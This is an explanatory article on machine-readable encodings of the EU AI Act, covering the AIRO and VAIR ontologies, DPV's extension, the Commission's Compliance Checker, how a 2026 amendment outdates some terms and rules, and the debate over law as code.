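No EU institution has approved any of these encodings. A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, but passing a Dublin shape has no comparable legal effect. If an authority later found that Acme had misclassified CVRanker, Acme could at most offer the shape's report as evidence that it had tried to classify it correctly.

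Competent readers can differ even on simple points. For example, the law firm Cooley's summary of the 2026 amendment describes the AI literacy duty as shifting towards the Commission and the member states, which must "support and facilitate" companies' efforts. The amended Article 4 does give them that task, but its first paragraph still requires providers and deployers to take measures themselves. Cooley adds that the substance of the obligation remains, but a programmer who worked only from the statement about the shift would assign the duty to the wrong party.

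Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and mentions no further conditions. That date appears in Article 111(2), which covers systems already on the market. The sentence with the date doesn't repeat this restriction, so an encoder has to decide whether a system first sold to a ministry in 2029 gets the extra year. The date's placement in that paragraph suggests that such a system doesn't.

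### The Commission's checker and the EU's legal data

The European Commission has its own tool, the Compliance Checker on its AI Act information platform. It asks questions about a company and its system and lists the obligations that are likely to apply. It resembles Golpayegani's web form for Annex III, but it covers more of the Act and comes from the institution that writes the guidelines. A provider can reasonably expect an authority to take the tool's questions seriously, but the result is still guidance and doesn't bind courts. A person also has to answer the questions for each system, so an authority couldn't use the tool to sort 10,000 files.

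For years, the EU's Publications Office has also given each act a permanent identifier, built from its type, year and number, and described it in RDF. Anyone can use SPARQL to find out which later acts amend a given law. The data can show that Regulation 2026/1744 amends Regulation 2024/1689, but they don't encode legal duties, such as a provider's duty to register a hiring tool before selling it. The legally authentic version of the AI Act is the text in the Official Journal.

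Two official lists come closer to a vocabulary of AI. One is the Publications Office's taxonomy of AI techniques, capabilities and systems, which DPV added in version 2.3, according to DPVCG's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026). The other is the law's new Annex XIV, which gives codes to types of AI system, such as AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0401 for emerging technologies, including agentic AI. The codes specify which systems a notified body, an organisation that certifies products, is competent to assess. A vocabulary that linked its terms to these codes would have some official categories to build on, though the codes don't determine whether a system is high-risk.

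| Encoding | Maker | Official standing |
|---|---|---|
| AIRO, VAIR and the SHACL rules | Researchers in Dublin | None |
| DPV's AI Act extension | A W3C community group | None |
| Compliance Checker | European Commission | Official guidance, not binding |
| Codes in Annex XIV | EU legislators | Law, for the designation of notified bodies |

### Seven texts between 2021 and 2024

The Dublin group had already dealt with a changing law before the amendment. The Commission's proposal appeared in April 2021. Texts from the French and Czech presidencies of the Council followed in June and November 2022, and Parliament's position followed in June 2023. Three more versions came out between February and July 2024, the last being the final Act.

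AIRO changed little, mostly in definitions taken from Article 3. The ISO standards changed at the same time. When ISO replaced its old risk vocabulary with ISO 31073, the group updated AIRO's sources but not its design. A new standard on AI terms led the group to revise some concepts and definitions, but one on AI risk management required no changes.

Because the specific terms were in VAIR, the group could add purposes from a new draft of Annex III without changing the core data model. This worked well, but a core is easy to keep stable when its concepts are as general as "purpose", "provider" and "risk", which would suit almost any AI law. Most of the judgements a lawyer would dispute are in VAIR's terms and the SHACL rules, which had to change with the drafts.

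Golpayegani and colleagues did not release a separate version for each draft of the Act. They wanted the first stable release to match the final Act, and left the intermediate changes in the GitHub commit history. Anyone who wants to know how the ontologies represented the Act in November 2022 has to reconstruct it from those commits.

### What the 2026 amendment leaves out of date

The amendment is a fairer test, because the group had already finished its design. The core passes. The amendment leaves unchanged all five definitions that AIRO takes from Article 3 (AI system, provider, deployer, operator and general-purpose AI model). It doesn't touch the text of Annex III either, so the wording behind Golpayegani's 28 patterns still stands. Elsewhere, several published terms and rules no longer match the law:

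| Change | What it affects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two new prohibitions | The eight patterns for Article 5, and DPV's terms for points (a) to (h) | No pattern or term for either ban |
| Machinery moves to Section B of Annex I | DPV's term for Annex I, point 1 | The term refers to a deleted point and an older machinery law |
| New definition of a safety component | DPV's definition, and the patterns that depend on the concept | Possible false matches |
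| Some third-party assessments no longer count | The method for products under Annex I | A further question to answer |
| Definitions of small firms and small mid-caps | DPV's "fully covered" entry for Article 3 | Two definitions missing |
| Shorter registration of exempt systems | The list of countries in an AICat entry | No longer required for these systems |
| Article 10(5) becomes Article 4a | Any rule that cites the old paragraph | Wrong source |

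The prohibitions are the most urgent, because they have applied since 2 December 2026, and Cooley points out that systems already on the market get no exemption. Point (ba) bans AI that creates or alters realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material. A new paragraph then sets different conditions for providers and deployers. If $G$ means that a system can produce the banned material, the conditions are roughly these:

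$$\text{ProviderBanned} = G \wedge \big(\text{Intended} \vee (\text{Foreseeable} \wedge \neg\,\text{Safeguarded})\big)$$

$$\text{DeployerBanned} = G \wedge \text{UsedForThis}$$

A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material without significant technical changes, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce the material.

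Adding a ninth and a tenth pattern won't be enough to express this. Suppose a company sells an image generator with good filters, and an advertising agency bypasses them to undress a model in a photograph. The agency's use is prohibited, but the sale was lawful. The Dublin rules label the system itself "prohibited", so they would have to either prohibit the generator or permit the agency's use. They also leave out the deployer, which the group had found unnecessary for the original eight bans. The new rules would need to label a particular sale or use.

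Somebody would also have to judge the safeguards. The European Union gives refusal training, output filters and restrictions on use as examples, and expects safeguards to match the state of the art. A provider must correct misuse that people report, so a judgment recorded at launch can become outdated even if the product and the law stay the same.

An AI safety component in a machine can still count as high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A program that infers registration and logging duties from the "high-risk" label would therefore give a machine builder the wrong list of duties. DPV's terms for Annex I don't distinguish Section A from Section B, so the program couldn't correct the error from the classification alone.

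The new text on safety components shows that encoding can also expose a problem in the law. A component now serves a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph of Article 6 excludes systems used solely for convenience or efficiency. The next paragraph includes them again if their failure would endanger "health and safety", but doesn't mention property. If the failure of a lift's energy-saving function could damage goods but not hurt anyone, the definition seems to include the function and the exclusion seems to remove it. To write the rule, a programmer has to notice this conflict, which a casual reader could easily miss.

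For products with radios, the data would also need to record why a third-party assessment is required. If the only reason is, say, radio interference that doesn't affect health or safety, the assessment no longer counts towards classifying the product's AI as high-risk.

### Updates and version numbers

The Dublin group does not appear to have revised AIRO or VAIR for the amendment. Golpayegani and colleagues mention that the amendment entered into force, but the last text they list having worked through is the Act of July 2024, and they describe no later revision of AIRO or VAIR.

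The latest DPV release that has clearly been published is version 2.3, from February 2026. DPVCG had agreed on two releases a year and scheduled version 2.4 for July. The agenda from DPVCG (2026) for 13 May lists work for that version on AI quality, transparency, model openness and documentation. Pandit (2026), in *DPVCG Meeting 24 JUN 2026*, announced a new address for the group's repository, with redirects from the old one. Even if version 2.4 came out in July as planned, the group would have had little time to account for a law published on 24 July.

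Until the updates arrive, users need to know which version their data rely on. Since 2024, each release of DPV has had its own permanent address, and the address without a version number leads to the latest release (DPVCG, *Changelog for DPV 2.0*, 2024). But the names of terms in the AI Act extension contain no version number, so if a later release changes a term's definition, any triple that uses the term changes meaning.

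Version 2.3 made two such changes. It replaced two terms for high-risk levels, which a program can detect because the old names are gone. It also narrowed the meaning of "service provision" without changing the name, which a program can't detect from the data. A provider should therefore record the version next to its data, and keep the old record when it moves to a new version. An inspector who asks in 2029 why Acme classified a tool as it did in 2027 will need the 2027 rules.

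Software can also flag terms that need a new look. AIRO already links definitions to their sources. With a list of amended provisions and a date of last review for each term, both of which somebody would have to add, this query would find the terms at risk:

```
SELECT ?term ?provision
WHERE {
  ?term    dct:source       ?provision ;
           ex:lastReviewed  ?reviewed .
  ?change  ex:amends        ?provision ;
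           ex:date          ?changed .
  FILTER ( ?changed > ?reviewed )
}
```

It would return DPV's definition of a safety component, because the amendment changed Article 3(14). It would miss the term for critical infrastructure in Annex III, because the text of that entry uses the phrase "safety components" but didn't change. To catch that term, the data would also have to record which provisions depend on which definitions. The new prohibitions wouldn't appear, because no existing term cites them.

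### Who uses the encodings

Golpayegani and colleagues looked for evidence that AIRO and VAIR are used in works that cite two of their earlier papers. For AIRO they chose the paper that introduced it, and for VAIR they chose *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*. They searched Google Scholar up to July 2026 and excluded first-author self-citations, duplicates, works not in English and works without accessible full text. They report 121 works, 63 for AIRO and 58 for VAIR, but 10 are in both sets, so there appear to be 111 different works.

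| How the work uses the paper | AIRO (63 works) | VAIR (58 works) |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | 9 | 21 |
| Related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reuse of the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |
| Reuse of the ontology | 22 | 8 |
| Adoption of the development method | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 |
| Planned use | 3 | 1 |

A work can fall into several categories. About a third of the works that cite AIRO reuse it, which is a good result for an academic ontology. But "reuse" includes works whose authors only took ideas from AIRO's list of concepts. It also includes the impact assessment ontology by Rintamäki and Pandit, although Pandit is one of AIRO's authors. Reuse also doesn't prove quality. Baldwin and Ghanavati count as users, but in their experiment AIRO's categories had no clear advantage over categories that language models generated.

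The two evaluations provide little evidence about the law because neither compared the rules' results with decisions by an authority or a court. One is a study of a method for ranking ontologies, and the other is work by Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs on the impact assessment template.

Nokia Bell Labs and IBM Research are the two industrial users. Nokia's researchers adopted the five concepts in several papers, including ones on impact assessment reports, mobile and wearable devices, and uses of AI generated by a language model. In another paper, they prompted a language model with definitions from AIRO and VAIR to analyse harm in AI incidents. IBM used AIRO in Risk Atlas Nexus, a system for managing AI risks, and in later work. IBM's underlying catalogue sorts risks by origin, such as training data, output or agentic AI.

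Nokia mainly reused the questions, and IBM the data model. The study mentions no outside group that runs the SHACL rules, which contain the most legal interpretation. It also names no regulator, market surveillance authority or notified body as a user. The closest case is Eticas, which audited VioGén. Its 2026 risk taxonomy for AI audits is one of only two works found to reuse AIRO through DPV.

Authorities have had little reason to use such tools, because the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. But this means that nobody who will enforce the Act has publicly tested whether the encodings can be used to answer an inspector's questions.

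### The debate on law as code

Supporters of machine-readable law mostly argue that it gives consistent answers and saves money. If 500 firms each pay a lawyer to work out whether a CV tool is high-risk, they will get different answers. With a shared encoding, two firms that enter the same facts get the same answer. Whoever writes the code also has to confront gaps in the law, such as the one about lifts and property.

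Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sets out the main objection in *Code-driven Law* (2020). Written law uses natural language, which people can interpret in more than one way, so someone affected by a rule can argue that it doesn't apply to them, and a court can adapt it to a case its drafters never imagined. A programmer has to choose one interpretation in advance, and the code then applies it to every future case. If the code also carries out the decision, making, interpreting and enforcing the rule become a single step, with no opportunity to object along the way.

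*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how programmers of Colorado's public benefits system mistranslated at least 900 policies into code. They had no authority to change who was entitled to benefits, but their errors did so in practice for the people whose claims the system processed. The encodings of the AI Act have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Lawniczak and Benzmüller's version of the ban on social scoring still includes a condition from the 2021 proposal that the legislators later dropped. The Dublin group's rule on manipulation applies only if the harm is of "extremely high" severity, a threshold chosen by the group, not Parliament.

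The strength of the objection depends on how people use the result. If the shape only flags a need for legal advice on point 4 of Annex III, as in Acme's case, the law stays flexible. But if a public purchasing platform automatically rejected every product that failed the shape, whoever wrote the shape would in effect be deciding who may sell to the state.

Defenders of open encodings reply that these are easier to contest than a consultant's private judgement. A critic can read the shape, look up the provision it cites, propose a correction and see what changed between versions. Catala, a programming language for statutes that Denis Merigoux and colleagues presented in 2021, goes further by placing each piece of code next to the paragraph it implements, and lawyers and programmers work on the text together. When the team encoded French family benefits, it found a bug in the government's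 own software. The Dublin rules offer some of the same benefit, since anyone can compare Golpayegani's first pattern for biometric categorisation with the narrower one that followed.

This is a good answer to the objection that code hides its interpretation, but a weaker answer to the objection about authority. DPVCG can correct a wrong article number, but it can't settle what "significant harm" means, even by a vote of its members. Correcting the repository also doesn't change the copies of the old rule that companies have already made. The people with the most at stake are unlikely to take part. A rejected applicant rarely knows that a shape classified the hiring tool as exempt, let alone where to report an error in it. She would need the deployer to tell her which rule and version it relied on, and an authority that could overrule the result.

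### Learning from shared data

Encodings may also be useful even if they aren't right from the start. Regulatory learning means that authorities use experience with a law to improve how they apply it, and eventually the law itself. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), Lewis, Lasek-Markey, Golpayegani and Pandit argue that the Act will need a lot of it, because it extends product safety law to fundamental rights and covers a technology that changes quickly. They suggest adapting the EU's open data policies to support this learning.

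Suppose the providers of 120 hiring tools in the EU database claim an exemption. If the entries use common terms, a query can find the 90 that rely on the exception for preparatory tasks. With free text in 24 languages, somebody would have to read all 120 entries to find them. If authorities then examine 40 of these 90 claims and reject 25, the Commission knows that this exception needs clearer guidance.

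Under the amendment, the AI Office directly supervises certain systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and must publish the decisions in which it finds a breach or makes a company's commitments binding. Encoders could test their rules against these decisions, much as the Trinity project plans to do with the examples in the Commission's guidelines. But the amendment also hinders such testing, because it deleted two items from the registration form for exempt systems, including the summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. The public can still see which exception a provider claims, but the provider has to disclose its reasons only if an authority asks for them.

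Shared data can also spread mistakes. If most providers classify their products with the same faulty shape, their entries will agree, and the agreement will look like evidence that the rule is clear. To detect the error, authorities would have to examine a random sample of systems by hand, including some that the shape had cleared.
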